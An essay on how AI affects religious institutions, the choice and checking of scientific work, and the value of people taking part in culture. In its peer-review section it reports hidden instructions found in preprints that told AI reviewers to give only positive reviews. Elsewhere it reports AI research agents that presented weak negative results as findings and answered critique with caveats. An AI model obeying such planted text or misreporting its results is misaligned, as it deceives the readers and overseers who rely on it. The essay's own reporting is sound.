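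The Buddhists who run Kodaiji are more relaxed. When Mindar appeared in 2019, Tensho Goto, a priest there, argued that Buddhism means following the Buddha's path more than believing in a god, so a machine may represent the Buddha as well as a statue can. He also liked that the robot would never die and could keep gaining knowledge. The need for a human preacher therefore depends partly on the religion, though visitors to Goto's temple still found Mindar less credible than a human.

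### Whether religions respond to their believers

Religions may not serve believers well, even though they need believers' money, labour and children, because religious rules are meant to be hard to change. Orbiter's *Why Did Evolution Allow Religion?* argues that religion anchors a culture's norms "because you can't bargain with gods". This helps when a rule protects the weak from people who would like to renegotiate it. It also protects bad rules, although believers can still bargain with religious leaders.

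In the United States, for example, the Episcopal Church's General Convention refused to let women become priests in 1970 and again in 1973. In July 1974 three retired bishops ordained eleven women in Philadelphia anyway. The other bishops declared the ordinations invalid, but some parishes invited the women to celebrate communion. In 1976 the convention, where elected clergy and laypeople vote as well as bishops, opened the priesthood to women. The reformers had a vote in the convention, and otherwise needed only a few bishops willing to break the rules and some congregations willing to accept the result. But the Church responded to some members against the wishes of others, and some of those who objected left.

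The sexual abuse of children by Catholic clergy shows that a church can depend on believers and still fail badly to protect them. In 2021 an independent commission extrapolated from a survey to estimate that clergy in France had abused about 216,000 minors since 1950, with a low estimate of about 165,000. The Church depended on Catholic families throughout that period, but the victims were children, who could neither leave nor vote, and bishops often kept accusations secret. Priests' visible sacrifices may have made things worse, because parents would find it harder to believe that a man who had given up marriage for God had abused a child.

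The economists Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that once abuse scandals in the United States became public, they led to lasting falls in local religious participation and charitable giving, with little change in people's beliefs. So believers can punish an institution without abandoning their faith, but only if they find out what it has done and either have somewhere else to worship or are willing to stay at home.

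AI could weaken this pressure even if nobody accepts a robot priest. A church short of clergy has to listen to those it has, and may have to consider ordaining people it used to exclude. If software took over most of the teaching, counselling and paperwork, a few priests could serve many more parishes, and the church could manage without the rest. It would still need worshippers, but they might have fewer allies among the clergy when they wanted change.

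## Science when machines produce the findings

A chatbot cannot absolve a Catholic, however well it speaks, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Evidence ties science to truth, no matter who gathers it, as long as they do it properly. Even if machines made every discovery in physics from now on, whether aircraft based on their results flew or crashed would still depend on whether the physics was right.

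A true finding can still be useless or dangerous to people. Science serves human interests because people choose the questions, decide how much proof they need when a mistake could kill someone, understand the results and decide what to do with them. Machines could take over all of this, and science could then become less responsive to people while remaining just as accurate.

### Choosing questions and setting standards of proof

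In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science should look for significant truths, since there are endless truths that nobody needs. He thinks significance depends partly on what people care about. Under the ideal he calls "well-ordered science", research follows the agenda that an ideal group of citizens would choose. The group's members represent the different outlooks in society. They start with their own preferences and revise them after learning from experts what research might achieve and from one another what other people need. They then agree on priorities, or vote if they can't agree. They also set moral limits on how scientists work and decide how to apply the results.

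Kitcher wants real institutions to reach roughly the decisions that the ideal group would reach. He does not want the public to vote on every grant, because uninformed voters might neglect research whose uses aren't yet obvious. It is hard to check whether institutions meet this standard, since nobody can observe the ideal group, but some failures are clear. In 2004 Kitcher and James Flory argued that medical research badly neglects diseases of the poor, given how much suffering those diseases cause. Under Kitcher's ideal, science could be well ordered even if machines ran every laboratory, provided that people's informed preferences set the agenda.

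Heather Douglas is concerned with how much proof is enough. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she argues that evidence alone can't settle this, because it rarely makes a claim certain and the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose tests leave a probability *p* that a baby's mattress gives off a dangerous gas. Withdrawing a safe mattress costs *F*, and leaving a dangerous one on sale costs *M*. Withdrawing the mattress has the lower expected cost if

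*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, regulators should act once the probability of danger passes 5%. A manufacturer that counts only its own lost sales and likely fines might treat a missed danger as three times as bad as a false alarm, and wait for 25%. At a probability of 10%, the regulators would act and the manufacturer would not, even though they have the same evidence. Training an AI system simply to be right as often as possible gives both mistakes equal weight, which amounts to a threshold of 50%.

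Richard Jeffrey replied in the 1950s that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to others. This helps, and AI systems can easily do it. But Douglas points out that similar choices arise earlier, when scientists decide what to count as evidence. Her main example is a study of rats fed dioxin. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides years apart disagreed about which showed cancer, and a panel sponsored by the paper industry found fewer cancers than earlier readers had. If software labels the slides, somebody still has to decide how it should treat borderline cases, and people who see only the final probability may never learn of that decision.

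Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) suggests that even science's tie to truth depends partly on a community. She argues that data support a theory only in combination with background assumptions, and that scientists easily overlook assumptions everyone around them shares. Critics who think differently are more likely to spot them. For Longino, a community is objective to the extent that it has recognised places for criticism, changes its views in response, has public standards that critics can appeal to, and gives a fair hearing to all qualified people.

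Machines might meet these conditions too, but not if they are all alike. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of missing a flaw in a paper. All three will miss it 6.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 40% of the time if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

### What AI use has done to the choice of topics

The largest study of this question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify which papers had used AI. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75%, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

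Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. Teams that used AI were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior members (1.99 on average, compared with 2.89). This may be good for the juniors who join these teams, but it leaves fewer positions where juniors can learn the work.

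To measure the breadth of topics, Hao and colleagues treated each paper's embedding as a point in space. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is the distance from the batch's centre *c* to its most remote paper:

extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

As a group, AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, with a median extent 4.63% smaller. This held in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work near the same popular topic without responding to each other. AI use was highest where data were plentiful, and was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact.

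The career figures are weak evidence that AI itself helps people's careers, since ambitious scientists in well-equipped laboratories probably adopt new tools first. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The figure for breadth compares AI papers with other papers, and does not show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics. AI papers were under 1% of the sample, so the total range could have grown while they clustered. Papers that use the same methods also share vocabulary, which might place them closer together even when their subjects differ. Most of the data come from before large language models.

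The pull towards plentiful data is the more worrying result, because it gives scientists a personal reason to choose convenient questions. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI may make it easier to search near what is already known and harder to search far from it, and treats the net effect on creativity as theoretically ambiguous. A shift towards questions that AI answers well isn't always a mistake. If answers about one disease came to cost a third as much, Kitcher's ideal citizens might want more of them. But they would also consider how much people need the answers, which a scientist trying to publish more papers has little reason to do.

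### Producing more and understanding less

Scientists might not notice the narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate supplies data (for example by simulating survey participants), a Quant analyses data and an Arbiter judges papers. Scientists hope all four will increase output and reduce bias, but Messeri and Crockett fear that science will enter a phase in which "we produce more but understand less".

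They describe three illusions. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may think she understands why it happens. Researchers in a field may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. And people may believe that AI has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and developers. They think better technology would not remove these illusions and might strengthen them by making AI easier to trust. They see little risk when a scientist uses AI for something she could have done herself, such as routine code.

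When they wrote, the direct evidence came mostly from outside science. In several experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, as did students who answered test questions with AI help. Hao and colleagues have since found evidence of narrowing, but not of what scientists believe about it. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, found that scientists who adopted language models posted more manuscripts and that polished writing had become a poor sign of quality. But it also found that those scientists drew on a more diverse literature, the opposite of what one would expect if AI always narrowed people's reading.

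### What machines can now do alone

Machines have gone furthest in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. One manuscript claims progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in the subject.

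Independent mathematicians have yet to confirm many of the results. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted says the batch includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it has not endorsed the findings. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI has already retracted or amended several papers. People edited the paper on the Riemann result to make it readable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and that result did not come from the standard procedure. Outsiders cannot calculate a success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish and one family may contain several papers on the same problem. Still, even if a large share of the proofs failed, the model would have settled more open problems in one release than most mathematicians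 do in a lifetime.

Machines do much worse when nobody can check the answer mechanically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, additional computing for experiments and access to the open web. The original researchers then graded each of the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

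They rejected both papers, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed ideas much like the researchers' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both stopped with more than half their budget unspent.

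The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the researchers later found, and they never recommended acceptance. Although the research itself needed to change, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Longino would say that the criticism had no uptake.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. But a partial repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, and the result could soon be out of date. For now, the result suggests that machines can do a great deal of research, but people still have to judge whether it answers the question.

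### Proofs that nobody understands

Many of OpenAI's proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, even if no person has read it. This is a stronger guarantee than human refereeing usually gives, but it can require a huge amount of code. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes an AI-written proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

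The proof assistant Lean can check that a million-line proof establishes its formal statement. People still have to understand the few lines that give the definitions and the statement, and check that those lines mean what people think they mean. If someone defines a class of objects so badly that it contains nothing, Lean will correctly accept a proof of any claim about all of its members.

Many mathematicians think this is far too little understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argue that solving problems was only ever a proxy for insight. A famous solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which others would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. If machines supply solutions faster than people can discuss and simplify them, solving problems is no longer a good proxy. The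 medallists also worry about students, who develop their skills on problems chosen by teachers. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further, calling theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its real product.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He says that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. Satellite navigation made the skill of finding longitude obsolete, and few people regret the loss. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what machines produce and to think harder about what is worth understanding.

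Nguyen is right that people can benefit from results they don't understand. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a full explanation of how they work, and a patient would be foolish to refuse one for that reason. But doctors can quickly tell whether an anaesthetic has worked and the patient has woken up safely. Understanding matters more when people can't quickly check a result by using it, or when they need to know where it stops applying. It matters most for a theorem with no practical use, because understanding it may be nearly the only benefit anyone gets.

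One disappointed reader quoted in Information Age said that, as an editor, he would have put the paper on one of his favourite problems "straight into the bin". Unreadable papers may be a temporary problem, since AI could learn to explain its proofs, perhaps better than many mathematicians do. OpenAI says it will fund workshops on understanding major AI results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also says that the company's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős has already inspired further work. But people will still have limited time to study explanations, so someone will have to choose which results deserve it.

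Critics also need to know how the machine got its results. OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind the October release. Scientific American describes an earlier case in which Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Anyone can check a Lean proof without knowing its history, but they need that history to tell whether the ideas came from somebody else's unpublished work, as the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. OpenAI denied having any access to his work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

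### Machines as peer reviewers

AI already writes a good deal of peer review, in which researchers judge a paper before publication. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, analyzed about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. It judged 21% of them to be entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, *Nature* reported in November 2025. Pangram has an interest in high figures, and machine learning researchers probably use AI more than most researchers do. But in a 2025 survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, 53% of those who reviewed papers said they had used AI to help.

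Human peer reviewers don't set a very high standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. AI reviewers could be more consistent, and they don't get tired or hold grudges.

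A consistent reviewer is easier to game, though. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, some of which told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Even without hidden instructions, authors could gain an advantage by having a model write their abstracts, because language models prefer machine-written ones. A paper that one eccentric human rejects can go to another journal, but if a few models reviewed most papers, one blind spot could affect a whole field.

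Some AI-written papers have passed human review. One of three manuscripts by AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop in 2025. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main conference of a large association for language technology, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that such successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a company can submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted.

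A safer arrangement is for AI to critique human reviews. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues had language models comment privately on reviews that were vague or seemed mistaken. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. People still decided what counted as good research. If AI wrote both the papers and the reviews, a field could publish for years by standards that no scientist had chosen.

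### Neglected needs and who sets the questions

Human scientists don't always choose questions that help people. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician whose response also appears in Proofs and Prompts, complains that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He thinks it would be strange to "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at meeting that standard. Patients have a similar complaint about medical research. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared registered trials with the research priorities that British patients and clinicians had agreed on. Drugs featured in 18% of the priorities, but in 37% of non-commercial trials and 86% of commercial ones. The other priorities concerned things such as physical therapy and education, which are harder to sell.

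AI has no career to protect, so it would work on an obscure parasite as readily as on a widely studied cancer. It could also make research cheap enough for charities and poor countries to commission their own. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024), Kexin Huang and colleagues describe a model that ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for more than 17,000 diseases, most of which have no approved drug. The model uses knowledge of well-studied diseases to make predictions about neglected ones. This partly answers the worry that AI always favours subjects with plentiful data, although a highly ranked drug still needs to be tested.

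Testing is often the slow part. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. An AI system can suggest a thousand treatments for a rare disease in an afternoon, but doctors still have to find patients, get their consent and wait to see whether they recover. Hao and colleagues recommend AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data as well as analyse the data they have. For neglected diseases, a clinic that keeps good records may be more useful than a better model.

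An AI system without ambitions of its own is still not neutral, because its owners have ambitions. OpenAI says it put its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each, only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. Commercial rivalry decided where millions of dollars of computing went. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians described in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, warns that they could lose control of their subject's agenda in this way. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott may have little effect on a company whose model can already do much of the research, and universities could have similar trouble bargaining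 with it.

AI would serve neglected needs only if the people who have those needs, or people accountable to them, set the questions. The priorities in Crowe's study came from the James Lind Alliance, which brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. This is a modest version of Kitcher's ideal group, though the volunteers may not represent all patients. Health ministries and charities could run such groups for many more diseases and pay for AI to work on the questions they choose. They would also need to publish how certain an answer must be before anyone acts on it, and let patients dispute that standard. An AI company could donate the computing instead, but patients would then depend on a favour, as citizens of an oil state do, and the company could withdraw it to compete with a rival.

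## Whether taking part has value in itself

A patient who recovers usually doesn't mind that she had no part in finding the cure, but a mother might mind a great deal if a machine did all the singing to her baby, even if the baby slept better. If she is right to mind, taking part has a value that doesn't depend on how good the resulting culture is.

Taking part has instrumental value if it leads to good culture, and constitutive value if it is part of what makes a culture or a life good. One way to tell these apart is to imagine a machine that supplies all the songs, stories, customs and ideas people use, and perfectly serves all their interests other than any interest in taking part. Its songs get babies to sleep, harmful customs disappear at once, and no owner can turn the machine against anybody. People may still sing if they like, but none of these results depend on it. If they stopped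 singing and their lives then lacked something, taking part has constitutive value; otherwise its value is only instrumental.

The test needs some care, because an activity can have benefits that its product doesn't. Three members of a choir might sing for different reasons. Anna sings because the church needs music, Ben because an hour of singing lifts his mood, and Clara because she thinks making music with her neighbours is part of living well. A good recording could replace Anna's singing, and anything that lifted Ben's mood as much, perhaps a pill, could replace his. Nothing could replace Clara's, because she values the singing itself. Ben cares about the activity more than Anna does, but he too values it only for its effects.

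### Experiencing and judging for oneself

In *Art as Experience* (1934), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that a painting or a score is only a product, and that the real work of art is what that product does in somebody's experience. He thought making and perceiving had much in common. A painter keeps stopping to look at what she has done, and a viewer has to select and connect what she sees, much as the painter did. Dewey also disliked the way museums and concert halls separated art from the ordinary life it came from.

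If Dewey is right, the perfect supplier can deliver songs but can't experience them on anyone's behalf. *Aesthetic Experience as Interaction* similarly treats aesthetic experience as an active process in which people's intentional actions are crucial. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that audiences do nothing, but it gives the mother limited support, because someone who listens closely to a machine-made lullaby is also active in Dewey's sense. So his account may be a better defense of attentive listening than of making songs, although he valued both.

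In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, C. Thi Nguyen asks why people insist on judging art for themselves when they take a doctor's word about pills. He imagines a museum visitor, Brandon, who looks only at what the audio tour mentions and always ends up agreeing with it. He also imagines a film lover, Kate, who thinks hard about every film she sees but sometimes judges films she hasn't seen. Brandon's individual opinions are better founded than some of Kate's, but Nguyen thinks her aesthetic life is much richer.

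Nguyen explains this by comparing the appreciation of art to a game. A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line, but taking a taxi there would defeat the purpose. He calls this striving play, in which people adopt a goal for the sake of the struggle. He and his spouse both try to win their board games, but avoid studying strategy guides separately because the games would be dull if one of them became much better. Similarly, people try to judge a painting correctly, but trying matters more than succeeding. They still have to aim at being right, because otherwise they would have no reason to look closely.

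On this account, a recommender system can be useful, because Nguyen accepts experts' suggestions about what deserves attention. It becomes a problem when the software also makes the judgment for people. The account also helps explain why leaving physics to machines seems easier than leaving art to them, because Nguyen thinks getting the right answer is usually the main point of science.

*Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* objects that Nguyen misconstrues the value of aesthetic belief. This objection is probably partly right. A composer who decides that her symphony is finished wants to be right, not just to have found the decision absorbing. Nguyen also leaves open whether the struggle is valuable in itself. Taking a taxi would defeat the purpose of a marathon for someone who runs for her health as well as for someone who loves running. So his argument gives people a reason to judge for themselves,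 but this reason could be like Ben's or like Clara's.

### The right to take part

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to participate freely in the cultural life of the community. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 21* (2009), which interprets a similar right in a later treaty, distinguishes access, participation and contribution. Access includes learning about culture and benefiting from what others create. Participation includes following one's own cultural practices and acting creatively. Contribution means helping to create the community's forms of expression, with a say in policies that affect one's cultural rights. The perfect supplier could give everyone excellent access and still leave nobody with anything they needed to contribute.

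The committee counts language, food, clothing, games and ceremonies as culture, so the right protects cooks and footballers as well as composers. Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, similarly includes anyone who wants to take part in artistic life in Global Issues' *Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025), she also argues that people value the process of writing a poem or cooking a dish, which draws on their past, ideas and family.

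But the right is weaker evidence of constitutive value than it might seem. The committee also protects people's choice not to take part, so a country would not violate the right merely because its citizens gave up singing for machine-made songs. Governments can also have good practical reasons to protect a right. The right to a fair trial, for example, matters largely because it keeps innocent people out of prison.

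### When nobody needs human effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines something close to a world with the perfect supplier, a "post-instrumental" world in which human effort has no practical use. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom worries less about machines taking people's jobs than about what he calls deep redundancy. In that condition even exercise and study are pointless, because tiny robots can train a body overnight and AI can edit knowledge into a brain.

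Bostrom thinks such lives could still be very good. They could contain intense beauty and pleasure, and AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must produce something of value, which deeply redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around them. If that is enough, an attentive audience can live meaningfully without making anything. But Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this view against its rivals, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

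Another of Bostrom's answers, which he calls sociocultural entanglement, seems better. The Independent's description of it includes making a gift by hand to express a feeling for someone. Even if a machine knitted a better scarf than your grandmother could, it wouldn't be one she made for you. Some religious acts likewise count only if the right person performs them. This suggests that a perfect supplier isn't quite possible, because part of what people value in culture is who does something and for whom.

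In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that work is structurally bad and that people should welcome its automation, though he still sees a danger to meaning. In an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, he discusses the idea that a meaningful life needs a link between what a person does and what happens in the world, as when a researcher helps to cure cancer. If machines find all the cures, the researcher no longer has that link. Danaher answers that people can withdraw from the "real world" and still flourish, for instance through games. He has also defended the possibility of meaning in virtual reality.

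Bostrom and Danaher both describe people who stay active after the practical results stop mattering. This makes sense if activity is part of a good life, but also if people simply enjoy being active.

### If only experience matters

Some philosophers think that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects how her life feels to her. On this view, Clara's singing is no better for her than a pill that gives her the same feelings. Most people can't take such a pill, and participants in the writing chains enjoyed writing more than reviewing, so even these philosophers have a reason to leave some pleasant work to people. But that reason lasts only until something else is equally pleasant. They must also say that you lose nothing if a machine knitted the scarf you think your grandmother made, as long as you never find out.

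Nguyen's own history with food is a problem for this view. He was content with frozen dinners and fast food until he travelled with a friend who knew much more about eating well. When he got home to his small town, he liked far fewer of the meals he could get there, but he thinks his aesthetic life had improved in some important ways. A defender of the view could reply that the meals he still liked gave him richer experiences, or that the trip did him harm and he won't admit it.

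The classic objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974 and again in 1989. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back, and you won't remember that you plugged in. Nozick thought people would not plug in for the rest of their lives, partly because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of the participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers refused to plug in, as did 71% in a later study that used a shorter description.

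In Weijers's study, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that ignored part of the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Without these people, about 78% of the remaining participants still refused.

A more serious problem is that people tend to prefer the life they already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Only 13% wanted to leave when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Only about half wanted to leave when they knew nothing about their real life, or when in reality they were rich artists in Monaco. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still argues that attachment to the status quo and fear of risk may influence people's answers.

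Weijers tried to reduce attachment to the status quo by asking people what a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, and had enjoyed that half more, should do. Of those asked, 55% chose the machine, so this attachment probably explains much of the usual answer. But a concern for pleasure alone doesn't easily explain why 45% chose a less pleasant life for her.

Other philosophers avoid the problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one inside the machine. In a study by Richard Rowland, more than 90% of participants preferred the real life for a stranger, but he didn't let them answer that the two were equally good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people prefer the real life for moral reasons, because a real scientist, unlike a simulated one, helps others.

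These experiments are only indirect evidence about taking part in culture. The perfect supplier deceives nobody, and people who listen to its songs still live in the real world, so someone could prefer reality to the experience machine and still choose listening over making songs. A closer test would offer two equally pleasant lives without deception, one spent making mediocre songs with friends and the other listening to a machine's excellent ones.

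### Whether most people were only ever an audience

Very few people have written a symphony, a law or a scripture, and billions of others seem to have lived well with what those few produced. If most people have always been audiences, replacing those few with the perfect supplier may not matter much to them.

This overlooks most of culture. Before the phonograph, people usually heard music only when somebody nearby, often a family member, was making it. People who never wrote a book told stories to their children, argued about politics over dinner, taught a niece to cook and sang at funerals. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights describes even children as bearers and transmitters of cultural values. All of this is easy to leave out because strangers would seldom pay for it.

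These ordinary activities also seem safer than professional ones, because people never had to be the best to take part in them. Parents tell their children bedtime stories even though the library has better ones. People still enjoy playing chess with their friends, although computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997.

But many of these activities need other people to be free at the same time. Suppose four friends like to sing together, but each independently prefers machine-made entertainment on 30% of evenings. Each still wants to sing on the other 70%, but any given pair is available on only 49% of evenings (0.7²), and all four on only 24% (0.7⁴). The American composer John Philip Sousa raised a related worry in 1906, that recorded music would discourage amateurs from singing and playing. He was at least partly wrong, since many later guitarists learned by copying records.

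### What the answer changes

Let *Q* be the quality of a culture and *P* how much people take part in it, each from 0 to 100. If *c* is the constitutive value of each point of participation, then

Value = *Q* + *c* × *P*

Suppose that a machine would raise quality from 60 to 100 and reduce participation from 50 to 10. The total value then changes by 40 − 40*c*. If taking part has only instrumental value, *c* is zero and people gain the full 40, so a good substitute removes the worry. If *c* is positive, people lose 40*c* by taking part less, and better songs from the machine will not restore it. Even a perfect substitute then causes a loss if it leads people to stop taking part.

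A loss can still be worth accepting. If *c* is 0.5, people gain 20 overall, and they are worse off only if *c* exceeds 1. The value of *c* probably differs across parts of culture. Most people would give up any role in medical research for a slightly better chance of a cure, but many parents would rather sing a lullaby badly than play a perfect recording. Constitutive value seems most plausible where people do things for one another, as with the scarf.

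Someone who thinks *c* is zero should concentrate on keeping the machines responsive to human interests. Someone who thinks it is substantial would also want to fund choirs and give children time to make up their own stories, even if the results were worse than a machine's, though neither view justifies forcing people to take part.

### Losing judgement through disuse

On a mixed view, people who stop taking part lose the ability to judge. If so, even someone who thinks *c* is zero has a reason to keep people involved, since their judgement does much to keep culture responsive. The problem doesn't show up in the case of the perfect supplier, because nobody needs to judge a machine that never goes wrong. Nguyen mentions a similar idea from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people's beliefs become empty words if they never have to defend them.

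Xanthaki claims that dependence on AI leads to a loss of knowledge, skills and self-confidence, and interrupts the passing on of creative skills. Her evidence is thin, since it consists mostly of statements that researchers and organisations sent her. She also cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment in which people wrote essays with ChatGPT, but it had only 54 participants and a few writing sessions, so it can't show that anyone's abilities declined permanently.

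Better evidence comes from other fields. In 2008 Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues showed people film clips of basketball free throws and asked whether the ball would go in. Professional players predicted this better than coaches and sports journalists, particularly when the clip stopped very early in the throw. The coaches and journalists had watched many throws, so playing may teach people something that watching doesn't. But people with a good eye for the game may be more likely to become players.

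In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. A few months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of examinations done without AI. This is worrying because the doctors had become worse at the same job. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods.

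Unlike these tasks, most cultural judgements don't have right answers, or at least none that can be checked so easily. Practice doesn't guarantee good judgement in the arts either. In 2013 Chia-Jung Tsay found that professional musicians were better at picking the winners of music competitions from silent videos than from sound recordings.

People may not have to do everything by hand to remain good judges. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots could still control the plane and read the instruments well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. If culture is similar, a mother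 who argues with her sister about which machine-made lullabies are good may keep more of her judgement than one who lets an agent choose.

Those pilots had learned to fly before they came to rely on automation. Children who grow up with machine-made culture may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high-school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Other students used a version that gave teacher-designed hints rather than simply giving the answers. They did much better in practice than students who had worked without AI, and about as well in the exam.
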